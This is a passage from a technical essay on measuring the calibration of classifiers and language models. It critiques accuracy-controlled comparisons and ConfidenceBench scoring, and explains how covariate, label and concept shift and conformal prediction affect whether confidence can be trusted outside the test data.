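$$\text{ECE} = |a - q| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

At *q* = 0.9, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the Brier score by 0.008 and, as long as the model is overconfident, lowers the ECE by 0.01.

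The two metrics depend on accuracy somewhat differently. The models' Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. Their reliability terms are 0.01 and 0.09, and their uncertainty terms are 0.16 and 0.24. Half of the gap between the scores therefore comes from calibration, and the other half would remain even if both models were perfectly calibrated.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the argument to models whose confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs differ by

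$$\text{ECE}_{\text{weaker}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{stronger}} = (a_{\text{stronger}} - a_{\text{weaker}})(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If two models both average 0.9 confidence on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, the model that is 20 points more accurate has an ECE 18 points lower. Similarly, the distilled models' ECE fell as their accuracy rose, while their confidence stayed near 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a confounder, and that comparing raw scores across models is unfair unless the evaluator controls for it.

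### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

Their method, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), gives two models the same accuracy before comparing their calibration. It does so in three ways, which they call views.

In an **instance-aligned** comparison, the evaluator computes ECE and the Brier score only on the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the models' accuracy is equal. In the experiments, this kept a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%. A stronger model may be more confident than a weaker one on the questions both got wrong, even if its overall score is better.

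**Distribution-aligned.** The evaluator keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If the accuracies are *a* with subscripts A (stronger) and B (weaker), the weights are

$$w_{\text{right}} = \frac{a_B}{a_A} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A}$$

If two models have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, each right answer from the stronger model gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 2. Out of 100 answers, its 80 right ones then count as 60 and its 20 wrong ones as 40. If both models always report a confidence of 0.9, this weighting raises the stronger model's ECE from 0.1 to 0.3 and its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.33, so both scores match the weaker model's.

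In a **candidate-aligned** comparison, the evaluator pools the two models' answers to each question and asks both models how likely each answer is to be right. Both models then judge the same answers, so the share that is right is the same for both. This task is somewhat different from rating one's own answer, and it can also show that a model favours its own answers over better ones.

Yang and colleagues applied all three to pairs of open-weight models. Some pairs were a small and a large model from one family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). Others were one model with thinking on and off (Qwen3) or with high and low reasoning effort (GPT-OSS). The questions came from FreshQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning. The researchers measured confidence as a number stated by the model, as the probability of "True" when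 the model judges its own answer true or false, and as the share of ten attempts that agree with the first.

Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the gap in raw ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's. This fits the argument about confounding, but we would also expect it if more accurate models really were better calibrated, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

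Reversals, where the model with the better raw score has the worse score after alignment, are more informative. In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the metric, the view and the source of confidence. In comparisons of thinking modes, it reached 65%. Judged by ECE, only 28.3% of the 120 cases had no reversal in any of the three views.

That last figure probably understates how stable raw rankings are, because each case has three chances to reverse and many of the gaps are small. To check, Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times. When they counted a reversal only if the raw and aligned gaps were both clearly different from zero, the share of cases with at least one reversal fell from 71.7% to 25.8% for ECE, and from 70.0% to 37.5% for the Brier score. The highest rates also come from small groups. The 53% rate, for example,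 is eight of 15 cases, from three model pairs on five datasets. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within ten points of each other.

Here is the ECE of stated confidence on FreshQA for two of the size pairs:

| Model | Accuracy | Raw | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.459 |
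| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 0.423 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 0.507 | 0.466 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.3% | 0.329 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.316 |

The larger model's raw ECE is at least 11 points lower than the smaller model's. The larger model is slightly worse calibrated in the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned comparisons, but better calibrated again when both models judge the same answers.

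Distribution alignment should not change the smaller model's score, because that model sets the target accuracy, but the published scores of both smaller models changed by 3.5 points. For the GPT-OSS size pair, the aligned figures on FreshQA and TriviaQA are the same as those from the comparison of low and high effort, so they don't show the 20B and 120B models aligned with each other. If the reversal rates were calculated from the same figures, one of the three size pairs had no proper control for accuracy.

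### What the controlled score measures

A more serious problem is that reweighting a model's answers to match another model's accuracy can make a calibrated model look overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated. To compare it with a model that has an accuracy of 0.6, the evaluator gives each right answer a weight of 0.67 and each wrong answer a weight of 4. Weighted accuracy falls to 0.6 while confidence stays at 0.9, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.3.

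If the weaker model always reports a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is 0.2, which means it is overconfident by 20 points. Distribution alignment therefore ranks it above a model that is not overconfident at all.

This isn't a quirk of constant confidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives some answers a confidence of *c*. After reweighting, the share of those answers that are right is

$$\frac{c\,w_{\text{right}}}{c\,w_{\text{right}} + (1-c)\,w_{\text{wrong}}}$$

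which equals *c* only if the two weights are equal or *c* is exactly 0 or 1. Consider again the calibrated classifier that gave 0.95 to 800 answers and 0.70 to 200. Reweighted from 90% accuracy to 60%, its answers at 0.95 are right 76% of the time and those at 0.70 only 28% of the time, for an ECE of 0.27. Matching a calibrated model to a weaker one will always make it look overconfident, unless it was completely certain about everything.

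Instance alignment has a similar defect. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.9 and a constant confidence of 0.9, another has 0.6 for both, and the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is. Both have an ECE of zero on the full set. They are both right or both wrong on 70% of the questions, and on 86% of those they are right. On this subset, the stronger model's ECE is 0.04 and the weaker one's is 0.26. Distribution alignment gives 0.30 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker one, so the two methods rank these perfectly calibrated models in opposite orders.

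What does the distribution-aligned score measure, then? If both models are overconfident in every bin at the common accuracy *t*, each model's aligned ECE is

$$t\,\mu_1 + (1-t)\,\mu_0 - t$$

with that model's own averages for μ₁ and μ₀. Since *t* is the same for both, the model with the lower weighted average confidence wins, and lower confidence in *right* answers helps it win. The score answers a hypothetical question: how overconfident would the stronger model be if it made as many errors as the weaker one, but kept its present confidence on right answers and on wrong ones? That might be worth knowing before someone gives it harder questions. It is an odd thing to suppose about a calibrated model, though, whose confidence is high because it is usually right.

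The appendices to *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* don't resolve this. The method assumes "conditional exchangeability", which means that the distribution of confidence among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, is comparable across the change in accuracy. The appendices state this assumption but give no evidence for it, and by the formula above, a model calibrated at both levels of accuracy would break it. Yang and colleagues do say that their mathematical example, in which two models differ only in accuracy, is an illustration and not a description of real models.

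They also justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight patients to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. In the analogy, the choice of model is the treatment and correctness is the confounder. But a confounder has to influence who gets the treatment, and whether an answer is right doesn't influence which model wrote it. Correctness is instead a mediator, because the choice of model influences it, and adjusting for a mediator removes part of the treatment's effect from the estimate.

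Candidate alignment avoids the reweighting problem because both models rate the same answers and each answer counts once, so a model that is calibrated on the pool gets a score that reflects its calibration. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and candidate alignment only as a diagnostic. Based on the algebra, candidate alignment seems the better default, at least for comparing calibration. Its drawback is that a model may judge a list of answers better or worse than it judges its own.

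None of this makes the confounding argument wrong. An ECE that improves only because accuracy improved is poor evidence of better self-assessment. Yang and colleagues offer ACE to supplement raw scores, not to replace them.

### Reliance and equal skill

Much of the disagreement goes away once an evaluator decides what the comparison is for. A clinic choosing between two dermatology classifiers wants to know which one to rely on as it stands, so it should compare their raw calibration on its own kind of cases, along with their accuracy and the harm their errors could do. A nurse can act on a calibrated confidence even if the classifier would have been overconfident had it been less accurate.

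A researcher testing whether a training method improves how a model handles confidence has a different problem. The method may also have raised accuracy, so some control for accuracy is reasonable. The simplest control is to compare models with nearly the same accuracy. The two training remedies that cut ECE by more than half allow this comparison because they left accuracy almost unchanged. This approach requires no weights, and a calibrated model still gets a good score.

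Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, examined how informative confidence is when skill is equal. They asked 20 language models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve each item in six benchmarks. For every pair of models, they tested whether the model that said yes did better on an item than the model that said no. They call this calibration, but it is a form of discrimination. They measured the association with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for perfect agreement.

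The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. This small signal disappeared when Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy. The exception was a set of competition maths problems, where τ averaged 0.072 and the signal remained after the restriction. Models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked whether they could, and almost all of the signal came from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model.

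When two models are about equally good, one model's greater confidence is very weak evidence that it is the one that is right. A company that sent each question to the more confident of the two would get almost no more right answers than if it picked one at random. The models seem to find roughly the same questions hard. In six of seven tests, the average judgement of all the models predicted one model's right answers better than that model's own judgement, repeated 20 times. However, the main experiment used a single yes or no given before the model answered, and a numerical confidence in a finished answer could well be more informative.

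### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, divided equally between spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer also answered all of them, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

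They rank the models by Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came top with 0.103 each, and the volunteer was next with 0.105. Part of that score is accuracy, and the published figures are enough to work out how much. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy *a* would score *a*(1 − *a*), which is the uncertainty term. The last column below shows how far the actual Brier score falls below that, which is resolution minus reliability:

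| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | *a*(1 − *a*) | Gain over constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
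| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

The two leading models tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview makes fewer errors, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence adds about twice as much information. The volunteer was less accurate than either but had the best ECE and the largest gain from confidence. Both models had lower Brier scores than the volunteer, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign that frontier models can match or exceed the human baseline. That conclusion seems too strong for a difference of 0.002 from one person, when the two models' own scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012.

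They also conclude that larger models are consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. This is true of the Brier scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a worse ECE than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly worse ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.198 against 0.188). The larger model in each pair is more accurate, which improves its Brier score.

Comparisons between models of similar accuracy are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 is only 1.5 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 and has half the ECE. The volunteer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right about equally often, but the volunteer's Brier score was 0.078 lower. These differences in accuracy are too small to explain the gaps in ECE and Brier score.

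Comparisons with the benchmark's baseline also need care. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. But a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always reports 50% would also do worse, with a score of 0.25. The score's uncertainty term is largest at an accuracy of 0.5 and shrinks as accuracy moves toward 0 or 1, so a model that is usually wrong can score well if its confidence is correspondingly low. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also score each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. This is better than dropping refusals, but it makes those answers calibrated by construction. It mostly affects the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models, which often declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books.

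### When calibration error and accuracy are the only results

Researchers who propose a new recalibration method often report its ECE and the model's accuracy, and nothing else. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that a useless method can win on both. They took a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, measured its accuracy on 10,000 labelled photographs, and gave that figure as the confidence of every answer on 40,000 others. This is the constant predictor again, applied to a real model. They compared it with temperature scaling and with two methods that adjust confidence to match frequencies in the labelled data:

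| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score, all labels | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 | infinite |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 | infinite |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The last row looks best if one considers only accuracy and ECE. Its accuracy is as high as any, and its ECE is less than a tenth of what temperature scaling achieves. The other two columns show its weakness. The log loss, which is the usual training loss computed on the test photographs, more than doubled. Part of that increase comes from Chidambaram and Ge's choice to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 labels, but a constant confidence loses resolution however the remainder is distributed.

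They worry that a subtler method could trade away information in the same way and that readers couldn't tell, though they don't claim that published methods are this trivial. Even influential papers often report mainly ECE and accuracy. They point out that Guo and colleagues, for example, put their log-loss results in an appendix.

To fix this, they propose reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error that forms part of it. Any score of the kind they study is the sum of a calibration error and what they call a sharpness gap. For the Brier score, the calibration error is the reliability term and the sharpness gap is uncertainty minus resolution. They also propose a diagram that draws the sharpness gap as a band around the calibration curve and shows how often the model uses each level of confidence. In this diagram, the constant predictor appears as a single point with a very wide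 band.

This works well for comparing recalibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays fixed or nearly fixed. When models differ in accuracy, using the proper score alone brings back the problem of 0.17 against 0.33, so the evaluator needs the calibration error, the sharpness gap and the accuracy as separate figures.

Chidambaram and Ge also warn about computing the Brier score only on whether the chosen answer is right, as ConfidenceBench does. A ten-label classifier that is always wrong and gives each answer a confidence of 0.11 would have a Brier score of 0.11², or about 0.012, which looks very good. Computed over all ten labels, its score would be about 0.90. A language model could similarly score well on a four-option question by picking an option it can rule out and stating a confidence of 0%. Its low accuracy would reveal this, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues do publish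 accuracy. They could also prevent it by asking each model for a probability on all four options.

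## What a test on familiar data can and cannot show

Suppose the developer of the clinic's classifier does measure its calibration, on photographs that it held back from the training collection. Of the answers at confidence 0.7, 70% are right, and the other levels match just as well. The nurse concludes that 70% of such answers will also be right for her own patients. Her reasoning has three premises:

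1. On the held-out photographs, confidence matched the share of right answers.
2. The held-out photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.
3. The clinic's patients will resemble the people in that collection.

The test establishes the first premise, and the second is true by construction if the developer split the collection at random. The third concerns the clinic, and developers seldom check it, often because they have no labelled data from there.

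The inference is sound if the third premise holds. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a guarantee for recalibration that replaces each bin's confidence with the frequency observed in labelled data. With two labels, ten bins and 1,000 labelled cases per bin, the formula gives at least a 90% chance that every bin's recalibrated confidence is within 5.5 percentage points of the true frequency. The guarantee applies to any model and any kind of data, but only for new cases from the same distribution.

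### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for the input, such as a photograph, and *y* for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. There are two ways to break down how often each pair occurs:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Distribution shift is any change in these probabilities. Researchers distinguish three kinds by which factor changes:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the clinic |
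|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each kind of input is | The chance of each outcome, given the input | More patients send phone snapshots |
| Label | How common each outcome is (the base rate) | What the inputs look like, given the outcome | Fewer patients have eczema, but it looks the same |
| Concept | The chance of each outcome, given the input | Possibly nothing | Dermatologists adopt a narrower definition of eczema |

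Label shift also changes the chance of eczema given a photograph, but unlike with concept shift, the old and new base rates determine exactly how it changes.

### Covariate shift

Suppose the test answers at 0.7 come half from close-ups taken with a dermatology camera and half from phone snapshots. The classifier is right on 90% of the close-ups and 50% of the snapshots, so it is right on 70% overall and passes the test. At the clinic, 90% of the answers at 0.7 are for snapshots, and the share of right answers becomes

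$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

The classifier is now overconfident by 16 points, although neither the classifier nor the relation between photographs and diagnoses has changed. If 90% of the photographs had been close-ups instead, 86% of the answers would have been right and the classifier would have been underconfident. A reliability diagram for the original test would look the same in both cases.

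A model that gives the true probability for every input doesn't have this problem. At any confidence *c*, the share of right answers in the new setting is an average over the new inputs that receive that confidence:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(\text{right} \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{confidence} = c\bigr]$$

If every term in the average equals *c*, the average is *c* for any mix of inputs. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) likewise notes that a model that had learned the true relationship would be calibrated on both the old data and the new. If the terms average to *c* only under the old mix, as 0.9 and 0.5 do, a new mix gives a different average.

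Both kinds of model pass the test with an expected calibration error of zero, so the test does not distinguish them. The argument also assumes that the model has learned the right probability for every kind of input it will receive, but good results on familiar inputs are weak evidence of this for unfamiliar ones. The argument further depends on what the input contains. If nothing in the image file shows which camera was used, even the best possible model has to give both groups 0.7. The change of mix is then a concept shift with respect to the information in the image.

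There is a useful middle ground between calibration on average and the true probability for every input. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. To see why this helps, weight each old case by how much more common its kind has become. Close-ups get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and snapshots get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The overconfidence in the new setting is the weighted error in the old data:

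$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.9) + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.16$$

If the developer had recalibrated close-ups and snapshots separately, both errors would have been zero, and no change in their shares could have done any harm. *Multi-CATE* (2024) traces this idea to work from 2022 on "universal adaptability", which aims for small bias across a broad class of covariate shifts not specified in advance. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the theory and find that the protection depends on how well the functions the developer checked can represent the weights. So the developer has to guess which groups will matter. In Ye and Li's simulations, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) often predicted better overall than a linear model but could have larger errors within groups.

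### Label shift

Now suppose the classifier reports a probability of eczema, and that half the people in the test collection have it. Among those with a reported probability of 0.8, 80% have eczema. At the clinic only 10% of patients do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of eczema change by the same factor as the base-rate odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \underbrace{\frac{0.8}{0.2}}_{\text{old odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.5/0.5}}_{\text{change in base rate}} = 4 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.44$$

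Odds of 0.44 are a probability of 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31. The reported 0.8 should have been 0.31.

The calculation assumes that patients with eczema at the clinic look like those with eczema in the collection, and that the same is true of patients without it. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider this reasonable in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. The assumption about patients without eczema is harder to meet, though. If most of them had psoriasis in the collection but most have ringworm at the clinic, the "no eczema" photographs have changed and the correction is wrong.

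It helps to count patients. Take a simple version of the classifier that reports only 0.8 or 0.2, and 1,000 patients at the clinic:

| Reported probability of eczema | With eczema | Without eczema | Share with eczema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

If the classifier gives eczema a probability of 0.8 when it answers "eczema" and 0.2 when it answers "not eczema", its confidence in its answer is always 0.8. It gets 80 + 720 = 800 of its 1,000 answers right, or 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all its answers is still zero, even though fewer than a third of its "eczema" answers are right. A clinic that checked only the pooled answers would miss this failure.

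Even a model that gives the true probability for every input in the old data loses its calibration under label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with a simulated problem where the base rate rises from 50% to 80%. They also prove that the odds correction works bin by bin, so it can exactly correct even a classifier that was calibrated only on average.

However, the correction can magnify small errors. Suppose that in the old data, 90% of the patients with a reported probability of 0.95 had eczema. Correcting 0.95 gives 0.68, but the true figure at the clinic is 0.50, so an error of 5 percentage points grows to 18. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore useful partly because the correction depends on it.

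### What unlabelled cases leave open

The clinic may be able to find its new base rate without any diagnoses. If the shift is a label shift, people with eczema still get the 0.8 score 80% of the time and people without it 20% of the time. The nurse sees that 26% of her patients get 0.8, so the base rate *b* must satisfy 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.26, which gives *b* = 0.1. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses similar reweighting to estimate the calibration error itself from old labelled data and new unlabelled data.

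But the same 26% has another explanation. The kind of photograph that gets 0.8 may have become rarer, while 80% of the people in such photographs still have eczema. This would be covariate shift, with a base rate of 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 ≈ 36%. The unlabelled photographs would be the same under both explanations, so collecting more of them can't show whether a score of 0.8 means a 31% or an 80% chance of eczema.

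*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example in which even the error rate depends on which shift has occurred. It proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be recovered without new labels only if assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given each input, so no single method works for every kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas call reasoning about uncertainty in the new setting "hopeless" without some information about the type of shift. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) uses the same word for covariate shift when the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly.

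Concept shift is even harder to correct for, because the inputs may not change. Suppose dermatologists narrow their definition, so that 30% of what they used to call eczema now gets another name. Among photographs the model scores at 0.8, the share with eczema falls from 80% to 56%. Reweighting old photographs by appearance can't produce that figure, because near-identical photographs get the same weight. If 80 of 100 such photographs are labelled "eczema", the share stays at 80% whatever the weight. The clinic would have to give the "not eczema" cases extra weight, and it can't know how much without new labels. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a comparable example in which two settings differ only in their labels, and no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which of two features a classifier should use.

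Methods that need no new labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the share of new cases whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on old data, and report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupt labelled images to several degrees, find the version whose average confidence is closest to that of the new images, and use the temperature fitted to that version. The method rests on their conjecture that a shift in the model's outputs can stand in for a shift in the data. This must fail in the nurse's example, where the outputs are identical under label shift and covariate shift. The method would give the "eczema" answers the same confidence in both cases, and that confidence could be right in at most one.

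### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The user chooses a target for coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, say 90%. The method's guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but it may not avoid the limits of testing on familiar data.

The clinic could take 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training and score each one as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis, so that a high score means a poor fit. It would then find the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the clinic would list, for each new patient, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for eczema, 0.24 for psoriasis and 0.09 for ringworm would get the set "eczema or psoriasis".

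The proof starts by adding the new patient's score, computed from the true diagnosis, to the other 99. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. A poor classifier also satisfies the guarantee, but with larger sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that independent cases from one distribution are always exchangeable, and that exchangeability is the property the method needs.

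This is the nurse's third premise again. If her patients are harder to diagnose than the 99 people in the labelled photographs, their scores will tend to rank high, and coverage will fall below 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with measurements of aircraft wing noise. At a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data and 82.2% on data resampled to create a covariate shift. Weighting the calibration scores by the known shift raised coverage to 90.8%.

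Uneven weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. By a common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, 100 calibration photographs are worth about 61 unweighted ones if half have a weight of 0.2 and half have a weight of 1.8. The weights also have to be correct. *JAWS* (2022) describes a method for unknown departures from exchangeability that uses fixed weights instead, but the coverage it guarantees is generally below the target.

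Even without shift, the guarantee is an average. If coverage is 98% for the nine in ten patients with common conditions and 20% for the rest, overall coverage is still 90.2%. The average is also taken over the calibration samples a user might have obtained, as *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) stresses, but a clinic has only one. Guaranteed coverage for each individual input would hold under any covariate shift, as a true probability does, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is impossible to ensure in general.

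Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that if the shift is unrestricted, the clinic can't use unlabelled photographs alone to guarantee coverage for each diagnosis without listing diagnoses needlessly, however many photographs it collects. They construct two populations with identical inputs. In one, a condition also occurs among inputs that the model scores as a poor fit for it. A method without new labels can't distinguish the two populations, so it either misses the condition in one or lists it needlessly in the other.

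A rule that always lists every diagnosis has perfect coverage but is useless. A more useful rule requires someone to label new cases. If a clinic with three diagnoses wants 90% coverage for each, with 95% certainty, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 46 labelled cases of a diagnosis before it can leave that diagnosis out of a set. If 2% of patients have the condition, finding 46 cases takes about 2,300 patients on average.

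### Inputs with no right answer

So far every patient has had one of the diagnoses on the classifier's list. Suppose some have scabies, and the list has only eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. With three labels, the classifier's confidence is at least one third at any temperature, but its accuracy on the scabies patients is zero.

If 10% of the clinic's answers at 0.9 are for such patients, and the rest are calibrated, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% are right. This is enough to change the nurse's decision. When a wrong treatment is as bad as eight referrals, treating a patient whose answer is at 0.9 is as bad as 1.52 referrals on average, so she should refer these patients instead.

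The earlier fixes don't help here. Reweighting needs old cases that resemble the new ones, and a collection without scabies has none. Conformal prediction fails too, because even a set that lists all three diagnoses leaves out the true one. The developer could add a fourth answer, "none of these", and train it on photographs of other conditions. But the probability of that answer would depend on how common those conditions are, so label shift would again be a problem, and nobody can collect examples of every condition in advance.

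A language model that writes free text can reply that a question has no answer. A multiple-choice test in which one option is always right can't measure whether the model's confidence is sound in such cases.

### Language models and test questions seen in training

An evaluator of an ordinary image classifier can know which data is familiar because someone has a list of the training photographs. Developers of leading language models mostly don't disclose their training data in that detail, so an outsider often can't tell whether a benchmark resembles the training data, or even whether the benchmark's questions were in it.

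Questions seen in training can make poor calibration look good. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Half the test questions were in its training data, and it gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 20 points on new questions. The seen and unseen questions are like the close-ups and snapshots in the earlier example.

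Seen questions can also lead an evaluator to make a well-calibrated model worse. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence and gets 80% of unseen questions right. Its confidence is correct for new questions, but the test shows 90% accuracy because the seen questions raise the average. An evaluator who recalibrates on these results will change 0.8 to 0.9 and make the model overconfident by ten points on new questions.

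Conformal prediction can give a guarantee even when the training data is secret, because it needs the calibration questions and the users' questions to be exchangeable with each other, whether or not either set resembles the training data. But if the calibration questions come from a public benchmark that was in the training data, and the users' questions are new, the two sets aren't exchangeable. Private questions, such as the 200 in ConfidenceBench, reduce the risk of memorised answers, but they may still differ from what users ask.

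The settings used to run a language model also matter. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and trained models fixed and varied only the temperature and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 0.902 when calibration used the same settings, 0.639 when it used different settings, and 0.508 with the worst choice of calibration settings.

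The clinic's cutoff shows how this can happen. At a temperature of 1, psoriasis had a probability of 0.24 and was included in the set. At 0.5, the raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0. The probability of psoriasis falls to e²/(e⁴ + e² + 1) ≈ 0.12, below the cutoff of 0.15, so only eczema remains. Other combinations of model, dataset and settings lost little coverage, and some ended up above the target. A provider that changes these settings after a calibration test may therefore invalidate the test, even if users still ask the same questions.

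### Is the familiar test still a necessary first check?

Developers can reasonably reply that a test on familiar data is a necessary first step and that no test covers every possible shift. The test takes few resources to run, catches gross overconfidence, and gives a baseline for measuring the effect of a later shift.

A classifier does not strictly need to pass a test on familiar data to be well calibrated at the clinic. One that reported 0.54 for the mixed close-ups and snapshots would look underconfident by 16 points in the test but be perfectly calibrated at the clinic. That would be luck, so a bad result is still a good reason to recalibrate or look further. The nurse can learn much less from a good result, because the classifier that is right on 54% of its answers at 0.7 passed the same test.

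The second half of the reply is also true, and Garg and colleagues' proof supports it. But the clinic doesn't have to prepare for every shift, because it has one population of patients and can have a dermatologist diagnose some of them. If only 108 of the classifier's 200 answers at 0.7 were right, that would be about five standard errors below the 140 expected from a calibrated classifier, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

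## How calibration changes under measured shifts

A clinic only needs to measure its own shift, but researchers comparing methods need shifts they can repeat on many models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made such shifts by damaging test data in controlled steps. Later work on the subject starts from their results.

### Photographs damaged in 80 ways

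In one study, researchers trained networks on clean photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then altered the test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each. This is a covariate shift by design, because the photographs change but their correct labels stay the same, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

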